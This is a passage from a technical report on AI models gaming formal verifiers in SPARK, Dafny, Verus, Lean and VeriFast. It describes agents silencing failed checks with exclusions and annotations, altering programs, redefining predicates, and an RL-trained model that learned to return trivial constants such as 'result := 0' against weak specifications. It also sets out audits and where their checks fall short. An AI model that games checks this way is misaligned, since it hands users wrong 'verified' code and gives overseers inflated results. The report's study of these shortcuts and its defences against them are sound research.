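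Philipp added a rule to the agent's skill file, a set of instructions it loads before starting work. The rule forbids using `pragma Assume` to silence an obligation that fails because the code or specification is weak. The agent stopped doing this but then used `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from verification in many places. This has much the same effect as `external_body`. GNATprove checks that callers respect the function's specification but does not examine its body.

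Philipp enforces the rules through the skill file and human review, and argues that a blanket ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` would be wrong because some code, such as the part that handles network sockets, needs it. That is a good argument against a ban, but a script could still compare each exclusion with a list that a person has approved and report any new one, as the Verus checkers do for assumptions.

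A different remedy worked in another SPARK project. In AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), Tony Aiello, a product manager there, describes asking an agent to translate part of a drone-coordination system from C++ into SPARK and prove it had no run-time errors. The agent proved very little and filled the code with `pragma Annotate` statements that justified the failed checks. Some of the code could not have been proved because the agent had copied bugs from the original, including one that could give a sensor's field of view a negative width.

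Aiello spent a couple of weeks working with the agent to split the code into smaller parts, give the numbers realistic ranges and fix the bugs. He then began recording the lessons in a skill file, and with only a first draft of that file the agent completed the proof automatically. Philipp's new rule had removed one shortcut, only for the agent to find another, but Aiello's instructions made it easier for the agent to find a genuine proof. The example covers only one service, and the post gives few details of the later run, but the result fits the evidence from VeruSAGE that models cheat mostly when they cannot find a proof.

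## Altered programs and weak contracts in Dafny benchmarks

How a model can pass verification without proving what was asked also depends on which parts of the file the benchmark lets it change. The first large Dafny benchmark protected each routine's contract, meaning its preconditions and postconditions, but let models alter the program. Later work prevented this. But protecting a contract doesn't help if the contract is weak, and there is no contract to protect when the model has to write it.

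### The DafnyBench rule and what it missed

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collected 782 verified Dafny programs, most of them from GitHub, and deleted their assertions and loop invariants. The model had to return each program with enough annotations for Dafny to verify it again. An attempt counted as a success if Dafny accepted the file, the model had left every `requires` and `ensures` clause unchanged, and it had not used `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, which tells Dafny to skip a method. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on about 68% of the programs. About 27% of the 782 programs needed no annotations.

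The prompt told models never to modify the lines they were given, but the rule covered only the contracts. One program, a binary search, has the precondition `requires sorted(a)` and defines `sorted` a few lines earlier. A model could redefine `sorted` to always return false. The `requires` line would stay the same, but no caller could satisfy it, so Dafny would accept any body. The rule also mentioned only `assume false`, although assuming the postcondition works just as well, as in the earlier `Max` example.

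*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, January 2026) showed a model changing the code itself. A loop in the program moves a position b through the array X until b reaches n. Whenever the element at b is at most p, the loop swaps it with the element at a second position, a, and moves a forward by one. The original program starts b at a + 1, but the model changed the starting value to a.

The model added the invariant `a <= b <= n`, which fails in the original program if `a` equals `n` at the start, because `b` is then `n + 1`. The model's edit to the starting value makes the invariant true. An honest solution keeps the original starting value and uses an invariant that allows `b` to be `n + 1`.

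The edit changes what the program does. Suppose the array is [2, 5, 1], with p = 2, a = 0 and n = 3. The original loop ends with [1, 5, 2] and a = 1, while the altered one ends with [2, 1, 5] and a = 2. A contract that described the result exactly would expose the difference, but many contracts are less precise.

### What DafnyPro's check contributed

DafnyPro is a system that helps a model write proof annotations. It uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's file, then compares what remains with the original program. If the two differ, it discards the attempt without running the verifier. This catches the edited loop and a redefined `sorted`. The check has to treat an added `assume` as code, because otherwise it would remove the statement as an annotation and the two programs would still match.

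Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each verified about 86% of DafnyBench with DafnyPro. DafnyPro checks for altered programs and rejects them, which can only lower a score, but Banerjee and colleagues do not measure the check's effect separately. They think cheating inflated earlier results but do not estimate by how much.

The parser did raise the scores in another way. The cruder method used to remove annotations for DafnyBench sometimes deleted only the first line of a multi-line invariant, and the leftover fragments kept 70 of the 782 programs from compiling. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70, which added 3.58 percentage points for the older model and 3.96 for the newer one, or about 28 and 31 programs. General hints about proving things in Dafny added more, 10 to 11 points.

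A model could not solve any of these 70 broken tasks without editing the program, so some of the edits that a strict check rejects may have been repairs rather than cheating.

### Templates in the vericoding benchmark

Another way to prevent edits is to never let the model return the whole file. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used this method for tasks in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. They published 12,504 tasks (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus) and ran their experiments on the 10,868 that passed checks for compilation, formatting and quality.

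Each task is a template with blanks for the program and for any helper functions or lemmas. The model returns one piece of text for each blank, and the harness inserts it into the original file. The specification lies outside the blanks, so the model cannot edit it directly. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model could still comment out the specification between two blanks by opening a comment at the end of the first and closing it at the start of the second. They found no model that did this.

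The harness also searches the inserted text for ways to bypass the proof. These are the constructs that the prompts name:

| Language | Forbidden constructs |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` |
| Verus | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` |
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` |

The prompts for Dafny and Verus also forbid "other verification shortcuts" in general. This matters for the helper blanks, where a model can write entire lemmas. In Verus, for example, it could add a lemma with the `external_body` tag, which contains none of the words in the table. In Lean, the model may use `sorry` temporarily to get feedback from the checker, but not in its final answer.

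Models had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. Together, the nine models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Answers and errors in the specifications

Some of the specifications give away the answer. In one Dafny task, the program must count the multiples of k between a and b. The template already defines a function, `CountDivisiblesInRange`, that computes this number with a short formula, and the postcondition requires the result to equal the function's value. A model can therefore write a single line:

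```dafny
result := CountDivisiblesInRange(k, a, b);
```

The program is correct, but writing it takes no knowledge of arithmetic. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent such solutions by marking functions as `ghost`, so they exist only for verification and the program cannot call them, but the model can still copy the formula. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to use whatever a specification reveals, and consider it the specification writer's job to reveal less.

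Other specifications are too weak. One Lean task asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates, so that [5, 3, 5, 2] becomes [2, 3, 5]. Besides requiring the result to be sorted, the specification states:

```lean
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1)
```

The specification was supposed to mean that every element of the input list `l` appears exactly once in the result. But the model returned the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted it. No x is in the empty list, and no x occurs in it exactly once, so both sides of the condition are always false and it holds whatever `l` contains. The specification should have required separately that the result has the same elements as `l` and that none of them repeats.

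Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. One of the poor translations was of a Dafny program that used functions for splitting text into lines and words but did not define them. The model that translated it into Verus wrote versions that always return the word "dummy", and replaced the long definition of valid input with `true`.

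These percentages are not estimates for the whole benchmark, because the sample contained only successes and small sources counted as much as large ones. Trivial tasks are easier to solve, so they are probably more common among successes than among all tasks. Bursuc and colleagues still regard the faulty specifications as valid tasks that differ from the intended ones, but including them in the 82% can mislead readers who take it as a measure of how often AI can write the program a user wants.

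### When the model writes the contract

A user who describes a program in ordinary language usually has no formal contract to give the model. If the model has to write the contract, it can make the proof easier by requiring less of the program.

In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 11 problems from NL2VC-60, their set of 60 programming-contest problems. Each model had up to ten chances to repair a program that Dafny rejected. Gemma 4-31B eventually produced verified programs for ten of the 11 problems, and GPT-OSS-120B for nine. The researchers then ran programs on tests from uDebug, a site where contest programmers share difficult inputs, and found "several instances" of verified programs with weak specifications. They describe the kind of case in which a program returns a constant that happens to satisfy the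 postcondition.

This can easily happen in one of their problems, which asks for the number of whole numbers x from 0 to L for which ax² + bx + c is divisible by d. The human-written postcondition requires the result to equal the size of the set of such numbers. A model could write `ensures 0 <= result <= L + 1` instead, which is true of every correct answer but also of a program that always returns 0. Erfan and colleagues do not report how many programs failed this way. They define their success rate by Dafny's acceptance, so it is unclear whether the ten and nine successes include any such programs.

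The postcondition can also be missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a method by Li and colleagues in which a model writes a Dafny program that the compiler then turns into Python. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but 1,539 of those had no postcondition. Although 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, for nearly all of them Dafny had checked only properties such as termination and array bounds, not whether the answer was right.

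Vempaty and colleagues think the model copied this pattern from the example in the prompt, so it was probably not trying to cheat. The example also has no postcondition and checks its results with `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. The researchers did not test other prompts, however.

Their own system, VCG, checks for missing contracts by requiring at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate from a separate specification file. This takes less than ten milliseconds, but it checks only names. It would reject the three correct clauses in the earlier `Max` example, which mention no such function, and accept a predicate called `MaxCorrect` that is always true. *AxDafny* (2026), another system that generates Dafny code, checks for missing and trivially true postconditions and adds a language model as a reviewer.

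All of VCG's verified programs passed the name check, but some failed hidden tests after Vempaty and colleagues translated them into Rust. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (15%). Weak contracts could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation or the tests.

### Changed and weak contracts in VeriFast

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers a different verifier, one that checks C programs and is especially suited to those that create and link objects in memory. The researchers gave models 303 functions, with the intended behavior described either in words or in VeriFast's language, and asked for everything else the verifier needed. They read the results and found that the models preserved the behavior of the code in 91.0% of cases and of the contracts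 in 92%, but VeriFast accepted only 31.4% of the functions.

The 8% of contracts that changed may not all be weak, since a model could also have made a contract too strong or wrong. These totals also don't show how many of the changed contracts belong to accepted functions, so they could account for anywhere from none to about a quarter of the successes.

A contract that is left unchanged keeps any weaknesses it had. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, a function should add a number to the end of a linked list, but its human-written contract requires only that the input and output be well-formed lists. This may be enough for someone who only wants to rule out memory errors, but a function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy the contract.

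### Testing the contract itself

Testing the program, as Erfan and colleagues did, can reveal wrong outputs but not a weak contract attached to a correct program. The earlier version of `Max`, whose contract guarantees only `r >= a` and `r >= b`, passes every test if its body returns the larger argument. But Dafny verifies callers using only the contract, so it cannot prove that a call to `Max(3, 5)` returns 5.

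Tests can instead target the contract. Each test pairs an input with a possible output, and the contract should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. For the input (3, 5), the weak contract accepts the correct output, 5, but also accepts 8. The tester should also check that every valid input satisfies the preconditions. Loughridge and colleagues proposed such tests in 2024. Post2Exe, a tool from the Rust benchmark VeriContest, runs them by turning the postcondition into a program that returns true or false.

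Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks, including Post2Exe, to the 1,316 VCG programs that had verified and passed the hidden tests on that benchmark. Only 535, or 41%, passed. The checks other than Post2Exe cover preconditions, code and proofs. Because these programs had already verified and passed the tests, most of the failures probably came from their contracts. This suggests that correct programs with faulty contracts may be much more common than wrong programs that verify.

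The method can miss a weak contract if the wrong outputs are poorly chosen. If the only wrong output tested for (3, 5) were 4, the weak contract would reject it and appear sound. Some postconditions are also hard to test because they apply to infinitely many values, which a program cannot try one by one.

### Mutated programs

Another method makes small changes to a correct program and checks each altered version, or mutant, in Dafny against the same contract. If the contract is strong, Dafny should reject every mutant that gives wrong answers. One mutant of `Max` always returns a, and Dafny rejects it because a may be smaller than b. Dafny accepts another mutant that adds 1 to the correct answer, which shows that the contract lacks a clause requiring the result to be a or b.

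The method can miss a weakness that none of the mutants exposes. It can also produce false alarms, because some changes don't affect the result. For example, replacing `a >= b` with `a > b` in `Max` is harmless, since `Max` still returns the same value when the two numbers are equal.

Loops can make a contract look stronger than it is. A mutant may fail verification because the old loop invariant no longer fits, even though the contract allows its output. One solution is to run the mutant, find an input on which it gives a wrong answer, and test whether the contract accepts that answer.

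### Equivalence checks

If a trusted contract exists, Dafny can compare the model's contract with it. *SkillForge* (2026) states the comparison as lemmas and has Dafny prove that the preconditions are equivalent and the postconditions are equivalent. For the weak version of `Max`, the second lemma would be:

```dafny
lemma SamePostcondition(a: int, b: int, r: int)
  ensures (r >= a && r >= b) <==>
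          (r >= a && r >= b && (r == a || r == b))
{ }
```

Dafny cannot prove this because it is false for a = 3, b = 5 and r = 8. Equivalence is a strict standard. *Re:Form* (2025) also counts one contract as better than another if its preconditions are weaker, so that it covers more inputs, and its postconditions are stronger. Any mistake in the trusted contract carries over into both comparisons. A failed proof does not always mean that two contracts differ, because the solver may miss a proof that exists.

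*VeriEquivBench* (2025) does not need a trusted contract because it compares the model's contract with the model's own program. Ordinary verification checks that every output of the program satisfies the contract. The benchmark also checks that, for each input, the contract allows only the output the program returns. The weak `Max` contract fails this second check because it allows 8 where the program returns 5.

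This check cannot detect a misunderstanding of the task that affects both the program and the contract. If a user asks for the larger of two numbers and the model writes a program that returns the smaller, with an exact contract to match, the check passes in both directions. The check can also reject a good contract for a task with several correct answers. For example, if a search may return any position where a value occurs in a list, its contract should not determine a single answer.

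### Proof coverage

Dafny can also report which parts of a program its proofs used. To prove a condition, Dafny gives the solver the known facts and the negation of the condition, and the solver shows that they cannot all be true. The solver can then list a set of these statements that was enough to produce the contradiction. If the negated condition is not on the list, the known facts already contradict one another and the proof is vacuous, as in the earlier `Find` example.

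The same lists show code that no proof used, such as most of the body of a method without a postcondition. But coverage can't detect a clause that the author left out. In the weak `Max`, the proofs of the two remaining clauses use every line of the body, so the report shows no unused code.

The following table applies the five checks to faulty contracts for `Max`. The program returns the larger number in every row except the last, where it returns the smaller one.

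| Contract | Tests of the program | Tests of the contract | Mutants | Program–contract equivalence | Proof coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Only `r >= a` and `r >= b` | Missed | Depends on the outputs tried | Depends on the mutants | Caught | Missed |
| Requires both a > b and b > a | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
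| Exactly describes the smaller number | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |

An equivalence check misses the contradictory precondition because both directions of the check assume that the precondition holds. Tests of the contract can catch all four faults, but someone has to know the right answers. If the same model writes the program, the contract and the tests, one misunderstanding of the request can put the same error in all three, so the tests miss it. Erfan and colleagues took their tests from uDebug partly to avoid this.

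## A Dafny training run that learned to satisfy weak specifications

A weak specification inflates a model's score on a benchmark, and in training it also changes the model, because programs that exploit the weakness earn rewards. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a training run where this happened. A small model's average reward on new problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but some of the programs that Dafny accepted did not solve the problems at all.

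### The model, the tasks and the reward

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. A much larger model would have been impractical to train on the eight GPUs available, because each training step requires the model to write many programs and Dafny to check each one.

The tasks came from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems written in ordinary language, with tests for checking solutions. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model write Dafny specifications for some of these problems for the vericoding benchmark, which Tan also worked on. Tan used 618 of the resulting tasks for training and kept 265 for validation, to measure progress on problems outside the training set.

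Each prompt contained the problem in words, its formal specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The harness extracted the Dafny code from each answer, assembled it with the task's template into a complete program, and compiled the program without verifying it. If this worked, the harness ran the verifier. The reward was:

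- 1 if the program compiled and verified
- 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify
- 0 if it did not compile, or if the harness detected cheating

To detect cheating, the harness compared the program's `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and searched the program for constructs that bypass the verifier, such as `assume false` and `{:verify false}`.

As in the *GAR* experiment, the size of a reward makes no difference when only one of the eight answers to a problem earns anything. In that case, training reinforces a program that compiles but doesn't verify, which earns 0.1, as strongly as it would a verified one. But if any of the eight answers verifies, those that only compile score below the average, and training makes them less likely.

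### From 2.2% to 58.1%

The average reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581 after 430 training steps. The thesis's abstract reports these figures as a "verified reward" of 2.2% and 58.1%. They include partial rewards for compiling, so they are not quite the shares of programs that verified.

The true share at the best point must be close to 58.1%, though. Let v be the share of programs that verified and c the share that only compiled. Then v + 0.1c = 0.581, and v + c is at most 1, so v must lie between 53.4% and 58.1%. Before training, the model may not have produced any verified programs, because the average would also be 0.022 if 22% of its programs compiled and none verified.

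After step 430, the validation reward fell to 0.539, while the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752. Tan interprets this as overfitting, meaning the model was learning things about the training problems that did not help it solve new ones.

Even the lower figure is surprisingly good for such a small model. Bursuc and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.9% of the Dafny tasks from APPS with up to five attempts at each, while Tan's model had only one. But Tan's model had trained on hundreds of similar tasks and Gemini had not, so the comparison does not prove that anything was wrong.

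### What the model had written

Tan then examined the model's answers to five validation problems, which the harness had saved throughout training. The answers quickly became shorter and were soon almost identical to those at the end of the run. When Tan read the programs, many were short because the specification required so little. Neither change is suspicious on its own, since a correct program can be short and a model that has found one should keep writing it.

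Tan calls this *specification hacking*: the model exploits a weak formal specification instead of implementing the intended solution. The thesis lists three patterns:

| Pattern | What makes it possible | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition leaves out most of the problem | Returns a constant, or does nothing | 1 |
| Specification leakage | A helper function or predicate already contains the answer | Calls the function, or branches on the predicate | 1 |
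| Optimizing for the build | Programs earn partial credit for compiling | Writes standard code that compiles, even if it does not verify | 0.1 |

Tan gives no frequencies for these patterns, even within the five problems inspected. Five out of 265 would be too few for a reliable estimate anyway, and Tan describes the inspection as "diagnostic rather than exhaustive". The thesis's conclusion still attributes much of the run's progress to specification hacking. That is plausible, but the inspection shows only how the model could earn rewards this way, not how much of the 58.1% came from it.

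### A box of size zero

The clearest example is a problem that Tan calls "Cowbell Packing". Judging by its name and parameters, it is the contest problem listed on the programming practice site Luogu as *CF604B More Cowbell*. Kevin has n cowbells to pack into k boxes of equal size, with at most two cowbells in each box. The task is to find the smallest box size that works. If the cowbells have sizes 2, 5 and 9 and there are two boxes, the answer is 9, because the two smaller cowbells can share a box.

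The method to complete, `solve`, receives n, k and a list `L` of the cowbells' sizes, and its precondition requires this input to be valid. Here is the rest of the specification, with the model's answer below it:

```dafny
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The only postcondition is that the result must not be negative. The program returns 0, so Dafny has to prove that 0 ≥ 0 and correctly accepts the program, even though no cowbell fits in a box of size 0.

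A specification of the actual problem could use a predicate `CanPack(L, k, s)`, meaning that the cowbells in `L` fit into `k` boxes of size `s`:

```dafny
  ensures CanPack(L, k, result)
  ensures forall s :: 0 <= s < result ==> !CanPack(L, k, s)
```

The first clause rules out 0, and the second rules out boxes larger than necessary. The proof would now be much harder. An efficient solution puts some of the largest cowbells in boxes of their own, then pairs the rest, the smallest with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. To verify it, the model would have to prove that no other arrangement allows a smaller box.

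One step of that proof shows why pairing the smallest with the largest is safe. Suppose the smallest cowbell, a, shares a box with b, while the largest, d, shares one with c. The boxes must then have size at least c + d. If Kevin pairs a with d and b with c instead, neither sum is more than c + d, so he never needs a larger box. A full proof in Dafny would need this argument as a lemma and a loop invariant to apply it to all the pairs, but the model earned the same reward for `result := 0` as it would have for that proof.

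The thesis's example of leakage is different because the program gives the right answer. The task is to compute the remaining area of a farm, and the template defines a function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, that returns ab − a − b + 1. The postcondition requires the result to equal the function's value, so the model calls the function. This is the same shortcut as with `CountDivisiblesInRange` in the vericoding benchmark.

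Tan counts both programs as specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. Someone who used the cowbell program would get wrong answers from verified code. The farm program would work correctly, and its only fault is that writing it taught the model almost nothing about programming.

### Why the cheating check did not help

The harness checked for cheating throughout this run, but neither program gave grounds for rejection, because neither contains an assumption statement, an axiom or a skipped method, and both leave the specification unchanged. A longer list of forbidden words would not have helped. The same is true in Lean, where a proof of an equally weak theorem needs no `sorry`.

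Tan's thesis defines a *strict success* as a program that verifies, preserves the specification and contains no forbidden constructs. It defines the *hack rate* as the share of verified programs that are not strict successes. Under these definitions, the cowbell program is a strict success. A model that returned 0 for every problem would have a hack rate of zero if every specification allowed that answer. The hack rate therefore measures tampering, so specification hacking requires a separate measure.

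The APPS tests could have provided one. Dafny can compile a verified program to Python, and running `solve` on a few test inputs would have exposed the cowbell program. The farm program would have passed, as it should. Tan does not report running these tests. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a system that produces verified Dafny programs as training data and uses test cases to filter out degenerate specifications before training.

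It is less clear whether training taught the model to look for weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues found that models without any such training also gave trivial solutions to weak Dafny specifications, so Tan's model may have needed to learn only enough Dafny to write the obvious answer. One test would be to give the trained model the stronger cowbell specification. If it still returned 0, it would have learned to give trivial answers regardless of the specification, whereas a real attempt at the packing problem would suggest that it was only responding to what each specification required.

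### Filtering the tasks

Tan responded by changing the training data. Ma and colleagues instead fix the specifications and let an audit's result override the verifier's.

Tan began with all 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed the vericoding benchmark's checks, instead of only those from APPS. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the problem's natural-language description, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. The filter also limited leakage to a small amount, but the exact limit is unclear because the printed formula lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage, probably by mistake.

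This left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for validation. APPS lost a larger share of its tasks than any other source. Only 196 of its 677 remained (29%), compared with 953 of the 1,657 from elsewhere (58%). This supports the suspicion that the first run's tasks were unusually weak, but it does not show how many were, because the filter also removed sound but easy tasks. Tan does not report having people check Claude's scores.

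The 7B model did much worse when Tan trained it on the filtered tasks. Its average validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then dropped to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training tasks fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the drop.

Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm learns only from differences between answers to the same problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

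1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

Suppose a weak specification accepts any non-negative constant, and the model returns such a constant in a fifth of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts passes is then 83%. For a hard problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.8%. Weak tasks can therefore dominate early training even if they are a minority of the data. Removing them makes the reward more trustworthy but leaves the model with fewer successes to learn from.

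### Four attempts at each problem

For the last run, Tan switched to a larger model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, and allowed up to four attempts at each problem. After a failure, the next prompt showed the model its latest program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced this by a quarter. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now brought a penalty of 0.5 instead of a reward of 0.

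The three runs compare as follows:

| | APPS tasks, one attempt | Filtered tasks, one attempt | Filtered tasks, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7B | 7B | 30B |
| Validation tasks | 265 | 230 | 230 |
| Measure | Average reward | Average reward | Share of problems verified |
| Before training | 2.2% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Best result | 58.1% | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| Final result | 53.9% | 9.7% | 31.1% |

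The abstract describes the last run as improving the "verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%". This is misleading, because the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward after its performance had collapsed. That average could even mean that 97% of the programs compiled and none verified. A better baseline is the 30B model's success rate at the start of the last run, which training raised from 5.4% to 31.1%.

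To compare the one-attempt and four-attempt runs more fairly, Tan estimated the average reward the larger model would have received for its best attempt at each problem. This estimate peaked at between 33.7% and 39.3% during training. The smaller model's best was 24.7%, so the larger model's advantage was about 9 to 15 percentage points, rather than the 21 suggested in the abstract.

Little of the model's success came from correcting mistakes. In a sample of 320 validation problems from different points in training, it solved 90, 87 of them on the first attempt. In a similar sample from the training problems, the first attempt failed 558 times, and the model recovered only 14 times. More than half the time, it eventually replaced its program with almost nothing. For one problem, it first wrote a reasonable loop with an invariant that Dafny could not prove, then submitted an empty method body.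 An empty body that compiles can still earn a reward of 0.1, the same as a program missing only one invariant needed for the proof.

### Why 58.1% minus 31.1% does not measure cheating

The 27-point difference between the 31.1% and the 58.1% does not measure the effect of specification hacking, because the two figures come from different models, with different numbers of attempts, and measure different things. The first is also the best result of its run, while the second is a final result.

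The tasks also differ. Only 41 of the 230 filtered validation tasks came from APPS, and the filter removed easy tasks along with weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has 30 weak tasks, 30 easy but sound tasks and 40 hard ones. A model that passes all of the first 60 and 10 of the hard ones scores 70%. If a filter leaves only the hard tasks, the same model scores 25%, a drop of 45 points, although the weak tasks contributed only 30.

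Other differences probably narrowed the gap. The larger model and the extra attempts probably raised the second figure, and the first figure may have been too low because some tasks were impossible. The first run's 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks add up to 883, the number of Dafny specifications that Bursuc and colleagues generated from APPS before their checks removed 206. According to the benchmark's readme, the tasks they set aside have specifications that do not compile. If Tan's first run included them, almost a quarter of its tasks may have been unsolvable without repairs to the template.

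A direct measurement would keep the model and tasks the same. Tan could run the APPS tests on every program that passed verification during the first run's validation and count how many gave wrong answers. To measure leakage too, Tan could have people label the 265 specifications as sound, weak or leaky, then report the model's success rate on each group.

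## A training run with an audit that overrules the verifier

Tan's main remedy was to filter out specifications that were weak from the start. Ma and colleagues take the specification as given and guard against two other shortcuts, altering it or assuming what it requires instead of proving it. Their harness runs an *integrity audit* on every submission. A program that fails gets no credit for verifying and is penalized, even if the verifier accepts it.

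The model works as an agent with up to 20 turns per problem. On each turn it can run the verifier and read the errors, run its program on an input, run the audit on its draft, or submit. It may submit several times, and the harness keeps the best score. In the *annotation repair* task, the model receives a correct program without its proof annotations and writes them. In the *code generation* task, it receives the specification and writes both the program and the annotations.

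Ma and colleagues trained five open-weight Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Some of the problems came from DafnyBench, and the rest came from the benchmark introduced in *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which turns 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects into verification tasks. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, checks the solutions to these tasks.

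### Comparing the specification and scanning the proof

The first half of the audit, the specification check, compares the submission with a stored copy of the task's specification. The copy contains each routine's name, inputs, outputs, preconditions, postconditions and termination measures, along with the types they mention. The audit parses both versions and compares their clauses, so formatting, comments and the order of independent clauses don't matter. For the earlier `Max` task, it would reject a file that dropped `r == a || r == b` or added `requires a >= b`. In annotation repair, the harness also compares the executable code, because the model is supposed to change only the annotations.

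The second half, the proof check, scans for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proof. Ma and colleagues name three families:

- unchecked assumptions
- axioms, admitted lemmas and other declarations without a proof
- directives that exclude part of the program from verification

The scan ignores comments and text strings. It rejects a construct only if the model added it, much as the Verus cheat checker does. SWE-Proof needs this exception for constructs already in the task because its models of the Python code contain, on average, one axiom for every two problems.

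The two checks fail in different ways. The specification check compares against a known right answer, so it can catch a change that nobody anticipated, and it typically errs by flagging a harmless edit. The proof check has no right answer to compare with, because a program can have many valid proofs, so it can only search for a list of known tricks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is "only as strong as the construct list". If a new version of a verifier added another way to assume a fact, the check would miss it until someone updated the list.

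The specification check also protects only what the stored copy contains. Ma and colleagues do not mention function bodies among its contents. They say in one place that the code generation task removes the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, and in another that it also removes the bodies of functions. If a postcondition requires `sorted(a)` and the model has to write the body of `sorted`, it could define `sorted` as always true. Every clause would still match the stored copy, and the scan would find nothing forbidden. Keeping such definitions fixed would prevent this.

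### Counting the obligations in advance

Ma and colleagues give partial credit for the obligations that a submission proves, so that the model can learn even from problems where all its attempts fail. The harness sorts the verifier's error messages into five categories. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1.0, preconditions and safety (such as array bounds) 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each.

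Let N be the number of obligations that the task contains in one category, and e the number of failures in that category. The share proved is

r = max(0, N − e) ÷ N.

The *obligation ratio*, Ω, is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task. Suppose a task has two postconditions and one safety obligation, and a submission leaves one postcondition unproved. Its shares are 1/2 and 1, so

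Ω = (1.0 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (1.0 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

The harness determines each N before the episode starts. For code generation, it does this by running the verifier on the specification without an implementation. If the harness instead counted the obligations in each submission, the model could raise its score by adding easy ones. For example, a loop with `invariant true`, which always holds, would add a third category with a perfect share. Ω would then rise to 1.25 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.71 without any progress on the missing postcondition. With fixed counts, the extra invariant does not raise Ω.

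For annotation repair, the harness adds hidden tests taken from a reference proof. It inserts each reference annotation into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. Inserting them as loop invariants would weaken the test, because a verifier may assume a loop's invariants when it checks that an iteration preserves them, so it would be assuming part of what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues tried both versions on deliberately worthless annotations, which passed most of the tests when they were inserted as invariants but only about a third as many when they were inserted as assertions.

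Even with fixed counts, Ω can be inflated in code generation, as one episode printed by Ma and colleagues shows. The task was to find two entries of an array that add up to a target. The model's first program searched inward from both ends, which works only if the array is sorted, and the task did not guarantee that. Dafny reported four errors about loop invariants, yet Ω was 1. A specification without an implementation has no loops, so N was 0 for invariants and these failures did not count. Dafny also assumes invariants it could not prove when it checks the rest of the method, and here the false invariants let it "prove" the postconditions. The model's later program was correct but had no invariants, and it scored only 0.67.

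An unproved invariant can therefore work like an assumption, and the audit allows it. The damage is limited because the verifier still rejects the program as a whole, so the model cannot earn the much larger reward for a complete proof.

### How the score ranks the shortcuts

The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1.0·[audit failed] − 3.0·[proof check failed] + 2.0·[verified with proof intact].

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. "Audit failed" means that the submission failed the comparison with the task. A submission must pass both halves of the audit to receive the bonus of 2. A model that never submits gets −1.5.

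| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| The partial proof above | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Verified after altering the specification | At most 1 − 1 | At most 0 |
| No submission | Fixed penalty | −1.5 |
| Verified with an added assumption | At most 1 − 3 | At most −2 |

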